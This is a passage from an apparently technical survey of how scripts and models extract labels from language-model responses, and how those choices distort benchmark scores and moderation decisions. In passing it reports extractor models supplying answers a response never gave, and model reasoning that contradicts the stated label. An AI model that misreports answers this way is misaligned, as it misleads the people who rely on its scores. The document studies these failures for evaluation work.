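| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged often gave the right letter and then continued in prose, so exact match rejected almost all its answers. Foundation-Sec scores far higher than Primus-Merged under exact match but slightly lower under prefix match. GPT-OSS's 25.5% is about what random guessing would achieve with four options, so the extraction patterns were probably picking up stray letters.

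Prefix matching would be less reliable in content moderation. It would correctly label "Not hateful, because the writer objects to the slur" as "not hateful", but it would also label a response that began "Hateful language appears in this post, but only as a quotation" as "hateful".

A label's name affects how easy it is to extract. Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, asked models whether a text argued for a position, argued against it or made no argument. Some prompts requested the words "For", "Against" or "No argument", and others requested F, A or N. Neither set is easy to find in free text, because "for" and "a" are among the most common words in English. Accuracy was higher on average with the words, but the models answered separately for each format, so the difference could come from the models, the extraction or both.

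Pietroń and colleagues also combined the answers to four prompts by voting. The algorithm in their paper counts every answer other than "For" or "Against" as a vote for "No argument". An unreadable answer would therefore have counted as a vote for "No argument" unless an earlier step removed it.

Sometimes the model's answer is ambiguous. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) describes answers such as "C. bank" when "bank" is option B. A moderation model could similarly write "1 (not hateful)" when 1 means hateful. One extractor might take the number and another the words, and no normalization can determine which the model meant. Molfese and colleagues had their annotators mark such responses as having no valid answer.

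### How the rule changes comparisons between models

Extraction errors can distort comparisons between models because the number of points each model loses depends on how it writes. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on a European language model, includes a small test with three other models. A person marked 100 responses from each model on each of four tasks, and a script scored the same responses by matching patterns. These are the results for two of the tasks, a general-knowledge test called MMLU and school math.

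| Model | MMLU, patterns | MMLU, person | Math, patterns | Math, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84% | 89% | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 79% | 85% | 59% | 90% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80% | 80% | 82% | 93% |

On MMLU, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen when the patterns extracted the answers, but five points lower when the person did. A hundred questions are too few to establish which model knows more, but both methods scored the same responses, so the patterns caused Qwen's lost points. The report attributes the reversal largely to Gemma following the requested format more closely. In math, Gemma's lead over Llama shrank from 25 points with the patterns to one with the person.

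In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, with 36 models and 15 tasks. They asked the models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, then compared pattern-based scores with a language model's verdicts on whether each answer was correct. People agreed with those verdicts 97.5% of the time.

A scoring script can miss a correct answer in two ways. In a parsing failure, it can't find an answer in the expected form. In a matching failure, it finds the answer but marks it wrong. Llama-3 70B wrote its answer in a form the script couldn't read on more than 60% of the open-ended math problems, and its accuracy there fell by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them from parsing failures. On multiple-choice questions it lost only 1.1 points. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, but only 0.5 of them came from parsing failures.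 Qwen fell about 18 places in the ranking of the 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose six.

A low parse rate would have revealed the problem with Llama's math answers, but nearly all of Qwen's multiple-choice answers parsed. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that many matching failures in other tasks came from answers that followed the format but contained extra words. A similar failure would occur if a script found "C. arid and parched" after the marker and compared it with "C".

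The extraction method can also change the conclusion about whether reasoning helps. Molfese and colleagues tested eight small models on a corrected version of MMLU, either letting them reason first or requiring a fixed answer format. When patterns were used to extract the answers, average accuracy was 57.6% with reasoning and 57.7% with the fixed format. With xFinder, a model trained to extract answers, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. The patterns concealed the benefit of reasoning because they found no answer in 8.2% of the responses with reasoning, compared with 0.6% of those in the fixed format.

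### Using a model to read the response

A model-based extractor receives the response and the list of labels, and returns the label the response gives. It can match "I'd leave this one up" to a label without a pattern for that phrase. To test how well this works, Molfese and colleagues had four people extract the answers from 1,000 responses. The table shows agreement with those people as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100.

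| Prompt | Patterns | xFinder, 8 billion parameters | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| No required format | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reasoning first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |

Using a model to extract labels helps little when the output has a fixed format. It clearly helps with free text, but even there it does worse than human readers, especially when the output includes reasoning before the answer.

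Some of the remaining disagreement is about what an extractor should do. The annotators marked a response as having no valid answer if its reasoning supported one option and its conclusion named another. But if the extractor's job is to record the stated label, returning that label is correct even when the reasoning contradicts it. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 such contradictions by having another model swap the final answers. The larger xFinder model reported no valid answer for 1.9% of them, and a smaller version for 0.6%. A platform therefore couldn't rely on xFinder to flag contradictions, though these figures don't show whether it returned the stated label or the one the reasoning supported.

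Extractors make a more serious error when they supply an answer the response never gave. Molfese and colleagues wrote three kinds of deliberately ambiguous response, none of which settled on an option. On the general-knowledge questions, the larger xFinder extractor still named an option in 15.3% to 58.9% of cases, depending on the kind of response. Those options were correct 68.2% to 74.8% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the extractor was apparently answering the questions itself. The smaller version named an option in 43.2% to 96.9% of cases, with accuracy close to chance. A capable extractor can therefore credit a model with correct answers the model never reached, while a weak one adds noise to the results.

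A moderation extractor could make the same mistake by judging the bus post instead of reading the response. The platform can withhold the post from the extractor because, unlike the second readers in re-elicitation, the extractor needs only the response and the labels.

Clear instructions also help. Berriche and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract and grade answers, and told it to copy the final answer, ignore options mentioned only during reasoning, and never correct or infer anything. In one response, Llama-3.3 named the right category of software flaw early, then went back and forth between others without settling on one. GPT-5.4 correctly recorded that there was no answer.

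People agreed with GPT-5.4 on all 80 decisions in a random sample. The researchers then checked 120 harder cases. In half of these GPT-5.4 had found no answer, and in the rest its verdict differed from that of a pattern-based extractor. GPT-5.4 was right in 113 of the 120. Its mistakes included accepting an answer the evaluated model had not committed to and missing one that it had. Across the audit, GPT-5.4 and the patterns reached different verdicts on 50,456 multiple-choice responses, about one in eight. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98.1% of these. Two models can share a bias, but together with the human checks, this agreement suggests that the patterns were usually wrong when the verdicts differed.

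GPT-5.4 also had the correct answer, which could bias it toward finding that answer in an unclear response. The model judges in *EuroLLM-22B* and *BERT-as-a-Judge* had the correct answers too, and returned only a verdict of right or wrong. This is fine for scoring a benchmark, but a live filter has to extract a label for a new post with no correct label to compare against.

### Reading label probabilities

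It is also possible to skip the written answer altogether. The prompt ends with a cue such as "Label:", the software calculates how probable each label is as the next text, and the script records the most probable one. If x is the prompt, including the cue, then

e = the label c with the highest P(c | x)

This method always produces a valid label and needs no patterns. But the model writes no reasoning, so there is no trace to check, and the label may differ from the one the model would have written.

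The labels in the bus example are awkward for this method because "not hateful" contains more than one token. If the script looks only at the next token, a high probability for "not" could reflect "not hateful" or "not allowed". Scoring the whole label is safer. If each word is one token, the probability of "not hateful" is

P(not | x) × P(hateful | x, not)

Every extra token multiplies the result by a number no greater than 1, which can put longer labels at a disadvantage.

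The script must also read the label from the right position. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions and got similar accuracy from generated answers (77.20% without worked examples and 75.20% with five) and from label probabilities after a plain prompt (75.80%). When he put the question in the model's chat format and scored the first position of the reply, accuracy fell to 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The rule works only if the reply begins with the answer letter, which it didn't reliably do in that format. The gap between this method and generated answers was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B, so no single correction would fix the scores of all three models.

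Molfese and colleagues also compared label probabilities with human readings of the written answers. On the same kappa scale, agreement was 94.1 when the prompt required a fixed format and 74.7 when it did not.

The audit by Berriche and colleagues found that generated answers and label probabilities can favor different models. On RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 led Gemma-4 by 40 points with generated answers (85.9% to 45.7%), but Gemma led by 27 points with label probabilities (86.6% to 59.2%). The two methods use the model in different ways, so this was not a re-scoring experiment. Qwen may have scored lower with probabilities because it normally reasons before answering, and the probabilities measure its preference before it has done so.

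That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.6 did better with probabilities on a set of 100 computer security questions from MMLU, scoring 80% against 57% with generated answers. The better method can therefore differ between benchmarks, even for the same model. Berriche and colleagues could not make the comparison for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the interfaces they used did not provide the necessary probabilities.

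## Unfinished, unreadable and forced answers

An extraction rule fails when a response has no readable label. The model may reach its output limit before answering, decline to answer, or write the label in a form the script can't read. The script still has to record a result, and the choice of what to record can change a model's score by tens of percentage points. In a live filter, that choice also determines what happens to the post.

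### Responses that stop too early

The software that runs a language model limits how many tokens the model can write in one response. The response stops at that limit, even mid-sentence. A limit of a few tokens is enough for a bare label, but if the model reasons first, the same limit cuts the response off before the label.

Verma measured this with Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 school math problems, changing only the limit.

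| Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 0.08% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

With a 256-token limit, only 40.8% of responses finished, yet 51.55% counted as correct. At least one response in ten was both incomplete and correct, probably because the model had already written its answer and was adding to it. The share of responses that hit the limit is a good warning sign, but it is higher than the share with missing answers.

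A generous token limit adds little to the average response length. When Verma raised the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, the average response grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, and 7 of the 1,319 final answers changed. Asking for shorter reasoning is a poor substitute, since the same model, with its reasoning mode on, used an average of 433 tokens when asked to think for 256.

Reasoning models are especially likely to reach the token limit before they answer, because the trace and the answer share that limit. With reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of its tokens on the trace and never wrote an answer. Its accuracy was still 8.4%, so the script must have extracted some correct numbers from the unfinished traces.

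Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, studied what happens when models have to answer tersely. They left the reasoning model Kimi-K2.6 out of their results because 99% to 100% of its shortened responses contained no visible text, as it had used up every token on reasoning.

A stop sequence, a string that ends the response as soon as the model writes it, can also cut off a response before the answer. A line break is a natural choice when the answer should fit on one line, and Berriche and colleagues found that RedSage-Bench uses one. Qwen3.6 writes a line break near the start of its reasoning, so all its responses were empty and it scored 0.0%. It scored 85.9% after the researchers removed the stop sequence, gave the model room to finish, and stripped out the reasoning before extracting the answer.

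In another case from their audit, GPT-5.4 never ran because the token limit was too low. The SecEval benchmark sets the limit at five tokens, but Microsoft Azure, which hosted the model, requires at least 16. Azure rejected all 2,189 requests, and the script saved the error messages as responses. The extractor then searched them for the letters A to D, and a few chance matches gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

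### Complete responses with no usable label

A model can also finish its response without choosing a label. When asked about the bus post, it might reply that it can't help with content that contains slurs, or that the verdict depends on details the post leaves out. Any label the script records for such a response is one the model never stated.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tested whether models under pressure choose options that do irreversible environmental harm. In one of their surveys, three of the 11 open models gave a readable choice on only 45%, 35% and 25% of items. None of the requests had failed, so they concluded that the models had not committed to a choice. But all three models reason before answering, and the limit was 800 tokens, so some responses may have been cut off before they reached a choice. The script has to save the reason each response ended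 to distinguish these causes.

In other cases the model gives a label but breaks the format around it. In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago (2025) asked seven small models to extract information from clinical notes and return it in JSON, XML or YAML, three common ways of writing named fields as text. When the prompt asked for one kind of information, such as medications, a standard program could read 94.4% to 100% of the JSON outputs, depending on the model, compared with 81.6% to 98.4% for XML and 75.1% to 97.8% for YAML. Common faults included endless repetition, missing quotation marks around values such as 128/68, and special characters that the model hadn't marked as ordinary text.

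The bus post could easily trigger that last fault. JSON uses quotation marks to show where text begins and ends, and the post has quotation marks around the slur. If the model copies that phrase into its "reasoning" field without putting a backslash before each quotation mark, the field seems to end early and the whole record, including the label, becomes unreadable. Posts that quote a slur to condemn it might then go missing more often than other posts.

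Sometimes the prompt causes invalid answers. The CyberMetric benchmark specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 copied the X instead of replacing it in 404 of 500 responses, while Foundation-Sec returned nothing in 490. Both models gave valid responses to a prompt without the placeholder.

### Ways to count a missing label

Suppose a model responds to 10,000 posts and the script can't find a label in 10% of the responses. Let *m* be this missing share (10%), *a* the accuracy on the readable responses (90%), and *q* the share of the missing posts whose reference label is "not hateful" (95%). The measured accuracy then depends on the policy for handling missing labels.

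| Policy for missing labels | Measured accuracy | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | (1 − m)a | 81.0% |
| Leave them out | a | 90.0% |
| Guess between the two labels | (1 − m)a + m/2 | 86.0% on average |
| Record "not hateful" | (1 − m)a + mq | 90.5% |
| Record "hateful" | (1 − m)a + m(1 − q) | 81.5% |

Counting missing labels as wrong makes sense if an unreadable answer is useless to the person who asked for it. Berriche and colleagues used this rule for the models they evaluated. They would have dropped a question if the judge grading the answers had failed on it, since that failure would not be evidence about the model.

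Excluding answers with missing labels can produce absurd scores. One task in the audit asks models to match a software vulnerability to the type of flaw that caused it, and the benchmark's own script ignores unreadable answers.

| Model | Readable answers | Unreadable left out | Unreadable counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Primus-Nemotron | about 13% | 71.7% | 9.1% |
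| Foundation-Sec | about 92% | 69.1% | 63.6% |

Gemma-4 gave two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct, so it scores 0.2% if unreadable answers count as wrong and 100% if they are excluded. Switching between these policies reverses the ranking of the three models. Neither score is a good measure of Gemma-4's ability, since it got 70.9% when the researchers reran it with standardized prompts and extraction.

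*ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) describes a random guess as the standard fallback when no answer can be read on a multiple-choice test. With four options, a model that never gives a readable answer would score about 25%, so a broken script could be mistaken for a weak model. The paper's own method compares the answer's meaning with each option and picks the closest. If its patterns find no answer, which the paper reports is rare, it uses the last sentence of the response. Because the method always picks an option, even a refusal would get a label.

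A change in the parse rate can also look like a change in ability. Adeyemi and colleagues found that Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on science and math questions rose from 36.5% to 71.9% when they told it to leave out small words such as articles and prepositions. Its parse rate also rose, from 49% to 88%, and unreadable answers counted as wrong. Accuracy among the readable answers was already about 74% before the change. At that accuracy, the higher parse rate alone would have lifted the overall score to about 65%. The full-sentence responses had a limit of 400 tokens, so many may have been cut off before the answer.

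To avoid such false gains, they report an improvement only if the parse rate was at least 95% before the change. The rate was lower in 45 of their 80 combinations of model, dataset and set-up. The lowest was 3.7%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on common-sense questions with a prompt that asked only for an accurate and complete answer.

### How a default label can raise accuracy

A *default label* is the label a script records when it finds none. In moderation the default is often the harmless class, because most posts are harmless and a platform doesn't want to remove a post by mistake. The measured accuracy is then

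measured accuracy = (1 − m)a + mq

The first term comes from the readable responses, and the second from missing responses for which the default happens to be correct. Subtracting *a* gives m(q − a), so the default raises accuracy above that of the readable responses whenever q is greater than a. In the example, accuracy rises from 90% to 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 90.5%, because the default is correct for 95% of the missing responses and the model is correct for only 90% of the readable ones.

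Of the 1,000 posts with missing labels, 950 are harmless and 50 are hateful. The script records them all as "not hateful", so it mislabels only the hateful ones. If 500 of the 10,000 posts are hateful, a tenth of the hateful posts stay up without a label from the model.

The problem gets worse if the model tends to refuse the most offensive posts. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 missing posts are hateful, so q is 0.70. Measured accuracy is then 81% + 7% = 88%, only 2.5 points lower than before, but 60% of all the hateful posts have passed through the filter unjudged. Labeling missing posts "hateful" by default would catch these 300 but also remove 700 harmless ones.

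A platform can estimate q by having people label a sample of the missing posts. If nothing is known about them, q could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The accuracy the model would have had with a label for every post must then lie between

(1 − m)a and (1 − m)a + m

as long as the labels already extracted stay the same. The range is 81% to 91% in the example, and its width always equals the missing share.

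These bounds can show whether a comparison is conclusive. Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on the science and math questions could have been from 36.5% to 87.3% with full sentences, and from 71.9% to 84.0% with the terse style. The second range lies inside the first, so we can't tell from the scores whether writing tersely helped or hurt. The same calculation for the share of hateful posts caught uses only hateful posts, and with answers missing for 300 of those 500 posts, the range is 60 points wide.

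### Forcing the model to give a label

*Constrained decoding* prevents most missing labels by controlling what the model can write. A schema defines the permitted outputs, for example a JSON record whose label must be "hateful" or "not hateful". At each step the software removes every token that would break the schema and scales up the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as a formula. In the notation used earlier, a permitted next token *c* gets the probability

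P(c | x, R) / Z

where Z is the total probability of all the permitted tokens before the change.

Suppose the model is about to decline to judge the bus post.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I can't judge this post" | 90% | removed |
| "hateful" | 6% | 60% |
| "not" | 4% | 40% |

The most likely record is now "hateful", a label that originally had a probability of 6%. The record doesn't show that the model would probably have declined. The same thing happens if the removed token would have continued the reasoning.

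A schema can also reverse which label is more likely when a label has more than one token. Suppose the model gives "not" a probability of 50% and "hateful" 30%, but would follow "not" with "sure" nine times out of ten and with "hateful" the rest of the time. Without the schema, "hateful" has a probability of 30% and "not hateful" only 5%. The schema allows only "not" or "hateful" as the first token, which raises "not" to 62.5%, and it allows only "hateful" after "not". The script will therefore usually record "not hateful". Single-token codes such as 0 and 1 avoid this problem.

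Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot reduce expected accuracy if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same and the schema permits the correct answer. Z is never greater than 1, so dividing by it cannot make the correct answer less likely. The proof is sound, but they count an unreadable answer as wrong. In the table above, constrained decoding raises the chance of recording the correct label, "not hateful", from 4% to 40%, and the chance of recording the wrong one from 6% to 60%. Accuracy improves, but a platform that sends missing labels to a human moderator would probably be worse off.

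Experiments on function calls, in which a model writes a structured request for another program to act on, suggest how often forced answers are right. Verma compared three models' free output with output forced to fit a schema, and checked whether each call named the right function with the right arguments. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B wrote valid JSON every time without the schema, and adding it did not change their accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and the share of correct calls from 52.0% to 57.5%.

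If the calls that were already valid stayed the same, only about 35% of the newly valid ones were correct (5.5 of 15.5 points), compared with 62% of those valid from the start. The unreadable answers were therefore probably worse than the readable ones, and a score that left them out would have been too high. The schema also turned about 10% of all responses from visible failures into wrong calls in valid JSON. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies this outcome as the concerning one for small models.

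A schema can include a label such as "cannot decide" to let the model withhold a verdict, but the model may not use it. When none of the available functions suited the request, Qwen3-8B correctly made no call in 91.5% of cases, but Mistral-7B did so in only 46.0%.

### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether a required format also harms a model's reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, all since superseded, with free text and increasingly strict formats. Accuracy on reasoning tasks usually fell as the format became stricter, and it fell most with JSON mode, which makes the output valid JSON. Unreadable answers were not the main cause. When the task was to give the last letter of each word in a list, Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 38 points lower in JSON than in free text, although only 0.15%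 of its JSON responses were unreadable. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as free text and sometimes better, which the researchers attribute to the narrower choice of answers.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply from .txt, a company that develops software for constrained decoding, Kurt points out that the two conditions had different prompts. One JSON-mode prompt for the last-letter task told the model to "use the tool" without describing a tool or mentioning JSON. Kurt gave Llama-3-8B better prompts and found slightly higher accuracy with structured output on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The last-letter test has only 150 questions, so its four-point gain is about six answers. These results refute the large loss reported earlier but are weak evidence of a benefit. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024)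 also reports major flaws in the original study, but still finds that structured output sometimes lowers accuracy.

Later studies separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Verma did this with 200 school math problems and five runs per condition.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
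| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking Llama for the format lowered its score by 3.4 points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 25.3. In an earlier run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its reasoning mode had been left on by mistake and the token limit cut off most of its answers. This made the format appear to have an effect that it didn't have.

In a larger experiment with six models, three tasks and four formats, *The Format Tax* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that most of the accuracy loss comes from requesting a format rather than enforcing it. Of the 39 combinations with a statistically significant effect, 36 already had one when the prompt only requested the format. Accuracy was 61.5% for free text, 57.3% when the format was requested and 55.7% when it was enforced. Enforcement raised the share of responses in the right format from 55.7%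 to 92.2%.

Both findings could be true, since a small average loss can hide a large loss for one model. Verma's argument that enforcement is to blame depends mostly on Llama, and he doesn't identify what went wrong in its responses. In both experiments, the models also reasoned inside the required format, while a moderation system can let the model reason freely and apply the schema only to the label. In a test closer to this setup, Nguyen and colleagues had six models solve last-letter problems in free text, then had another model extract the answers from the same reasoning with and without constraints. The constraints raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for every model.

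### Free reasoning with a forced label

There are two main ways to apply the schema only at the end. In *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026), the model reasons freely until it writes a trigger token, and the software then enforces the schema for the rest of the response. The other way is to ask for the label in a separate request after the reasoning is complete.

Northen and Wang adopted the second approach after tight token limits left about 95% of responses from two reasoning models unreadable. They first tried comparing the probabilities of the options, but this still left as few as 1% to 31% of answers usable for the worst-affected models. Their replacement has four steps:

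1. The model reasons freely until it finishes.
2. A second request, limited by a schema, extracts the option it chose.
3. If that fails, the script asks one follow-up question.
4. The script records whether each answer came from the schema, from the follow-up or not at all.

This made 96% to 100% of the affected models' answers usable. Models that don't reason first got similar scores with either method, which suggests that the new method didn't distort their results much.

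The record of where each answer came from matters because an answer to the schema request isn't equivalent to an answer to a follow-up question. In the survey of 11 open models, all 240 of Mistral-Small-3.2's answers came from the schema request. For GLM-4.5-Air, 236 of 240 came from the follow-up question and the other four were missing. Both models have a parse rate above 98%, but almost every GLM label answers a second question and may differ from the one the model would have given the first time. For the three models that rarely committed to a choice, Northen and Wang published the share of usable answers and withheld the scores.

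## How processing hides a mismatch, and how it can expose one

A follow-up question can get a label from a model that gave none, but it can also replace a label the model had already written, as can many other processing steps. Suppose a model's trace on the bus post supports "not hateful" but its last line gives the label "hateful". Most results files have room for only one label per post, and each common way of reducing two labels to one can hide that they differed.

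### Deleting, retrying and voting

The simplest way to hide a mismatch is to delete the reasoning trace. A platform might do this to save space, or its script might save only the channel that carries the final answer. The file then contains the model's declared label, "hateful", but nobody can tell which label the reasoning supported. Running the model again doesn't help, because it will write a new trace. Removing the trace before extracting the label is often sensible, and does no harm if the original output is kept.

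Retrying also discards evidence. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in a pipeline that checked each JSON response against a schema and sent failures back with the error message, up to three times. All 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed because it put Markdown code fences around the JSON, but it eventually produced a valid response for 451 tasks. A file of only the final outputs would show a 95% success rate and no sign of the failed first attempts.

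A check like this covers only the form of a response, so a response whose reasoning contradicts its label passes on the first attempt if it is valid JSON. If the JSON is broken, a new attempt replaces the whole response, and both the reasoning and the label may change.

Retrying can also change the mix of labels. *UnpredictaBench*, a test of how well models produce random samples, discards unreadable outputs and tries again up to five times. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) states that this does not bias its measurements, but that is true only if the unreadable outputs would have contained the same mix of answers as the readable ones. Suppose a model declares a borderline post "hateful" half the time. Its "hateful" responses quote the slur more often, which breaks the JSON, so only 60% of them are readable, compared with 90% of the others. If the script retries until it gets a readable response,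 the share of "hateful" labels is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%

A platform that retries failed outputs can avoid hiding the failures by saving every attempt. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) includes a second analysis that counts a failed first attempt as wrong even if the retry succeeded. *BenSyc* (2026), a test of whether models flatter users in Bengali, retries broken outputs but logs the failures.

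In majority voting, the model answers the same question several times and the script records the most common answer. If s₁ to sₙ are the stated labels, then

e = the label c that the largest number of s₁, …, sₙ are equal to

This often improves accuracy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that with 40 samples, the score of PaLM-540B, an old model, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on school math problems. But the formula doesn't include the traces. Suppose every trace about the bus post supports "not hateful", and each stated label independently has a 10% chance of being "hateful". A majority vote over five labels is then wrong less than 1% of the time. Voting has improved the decision, but the file doesn't show that about one response in ten contradicted itself.

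If the model has a 60% chance of a slip on this post, the majority vote is wrong 68% of the time, and the error looks like a consensus. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample. It also tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none improved on a plain majority.

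### Leaving out responses with two answers

Some contradictory responses are left out of the results because the parser can't extract a single answer from them. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on simple tasks such as adding and sorting. They checked 500 responses by hand and found that their parser had failed on 1.3%. In 47% of the failures, the model had given several contradictory answers.

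They excluded unreadable responses from accuracy on the grounds that the failures were "genuine model issues rather than parser limitations". That seems a better reason to count them than to exclude them. If a model contradicts itself, excluding the response keeps one of its own errors out of its score.

Contradictory answers made up only about 0.6% of all responses. That figure is uncertain because a failure rate of 1.3% means six or seven responses out of 500, and 47% of six or seven is not a whole number. Still, 0.6% would matter in moderation, where Nghiem and colleagues found that contradictions can be equally rare. Excluding unreadable responses could remove many of the mismatches that a count is meant to find.

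A separate category keeps these cases in the data. Ovalle and colleagues let annotators choose "Multiple Answers" for a trace that ends with more than one option and no clear preference.

### Taking the label from the trace

A search of the whole response can record t instead of s. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know how widely a cultural norm applies, reads the word after "Label:". If that field is missing, it searches the full response for keywords. *PAIR* (2026), which describes a method for making models faster, reads the text after "Final Answer:" or, if that field is missing, the first line of the output. When a model reasons first, that line is usually the start of its reasoning.

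*RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether models' reasoning is faithful, similarly tells its judge model to take a final answer from the explanation and record it if the response doesn't give one. The recorded answer then automatically agrees with the explanation.

A second model can choose between conflicting answers without any explicit rule. In *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulating groups of agents, one model writes its reasoning and intended action in plain text, and another, GPT-4.1 mini by default, converts the text into JSON. If the reasoning supports one action but the stated action is different, and the schema has a single field for the action, the second model has to pick one and the JSON won't show the conflict.

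### Answer Regeneration

*Answer Regeneration* makes this kind of restatement the standard way to read every response. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, proposed it after finding that extraction rules often misread reasoning models. In one Qwen3-32B response, one rule found nothing, another took an answer from inside the reasoning, and a third recorded "C" because that letter was a unit of measurement in the answer's text. Their method adds a second call to the model:

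1. The model reasons and answers as usual, within a limit of 4,096 tokens.
2. The program turns the reasoning mode off and gives the same model the original prompt, its whole output and the word "Answer:".
3. On multiple-choice questions, the program records the option with the highest probability. On open questions, the model writes a short answer that is easy to extract.

They compared it with five extraction rules on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The table shows the best rule for each model.

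| Model | Best rule | Answer Regeneration | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 87.1% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.8% | 85.0% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 83.3% | 1.2 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 64.8% | 68.8% | 4.0 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 |

The gains on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, ranged from 0.3 to 8.1 points. On school math problems the method beat the best rule for four of the five models, but for Qwen3-8B it scored 0.8 points lower.

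Answer Regeneration also changed the ranking on MMLU. Qwen3-14B ranked above Qwen3-32B with the best rules, but Qwen3-32B came first with the extra call. Jo and colleagues think the earlier order was an artifact, since larger models usually do better. This is plausible, but producing the expected ranking is weak evidence that a scoring method works. Srivastava and colleagues also found Qwen3-14B ahead of Qwen3-32B, by 86.5% to 84.1%, on their basic math tasks. Extraction could have affected that result too, because the smaller model followed instructions in 99% of responses and the larger one in 93%.

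Some of the gain comes from responses with no stated label. Depending on the model, between 2.8% and 6.8% of outputs ended before the reasoning was complete, and the extra call chooses an answer for these too. The best rule already got 37.1% of Qwen3-32B's unfinished responses right. Perfect answers to the rest would add only 1.8 points, so most of that model's 5.0-point gain must come from finished responses. For the other four models, unfinished responses could in principle account for the whole gain.

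The strongest evidence for the method is a human check. Jo and colleagues hand-labeled the answers in 300 responses, from three models, where the rules and the extra call disagreed. The extra call matched the human label far more often than the rules did, so the rules were misreading many responses. But the annotators took the answer from the model's thoughts, so the check shows how well the method recovers t, not how often it departs from s. The results also exclude responses that gave no definite answer or several option letters, which are the ones most likely to contain a contradiction.

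### Does the extra call read the trace or answer again?

If the extra call only reads the output, a weak model should be able to do it. Jo and colleagues tried this, and it mostly worked. Accuracy was 86.3% when Qwen3-0.6B read Qwen3-32B's outputs and 87.1% when Qwen3-32B read its own. A model as small as Qwen3-0.6B would get far fewer of these questions right by itself, so most of the answers must have been plain in the outputs.

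A capable model that reads another model's output may add its own knowledge. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it read its own outputs and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B read them. Qwen3-8B may just be a better reader, but it also scores 72.2% on the test without any reasoning, so it could have supplied some answers itself. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model to produce and read the outputs, which avoids crediting one model with another's knowledge but doesn't stop the model from answering the question a second time.

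The
form of the call that asks for the final answer makes a large difference. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) removed the reasoning trace and asked models for answers to a hard math exam. OLMo-3.1-32B got 28.33% right and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.33% when they could write freely, because they solved the problems again, but both got 0% when they had to complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is". *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) uses a similar phrase to get a clean final answer. A fixed phrase gives less protection against a new answer in moderation, where a model can often choose a label without reasoning.

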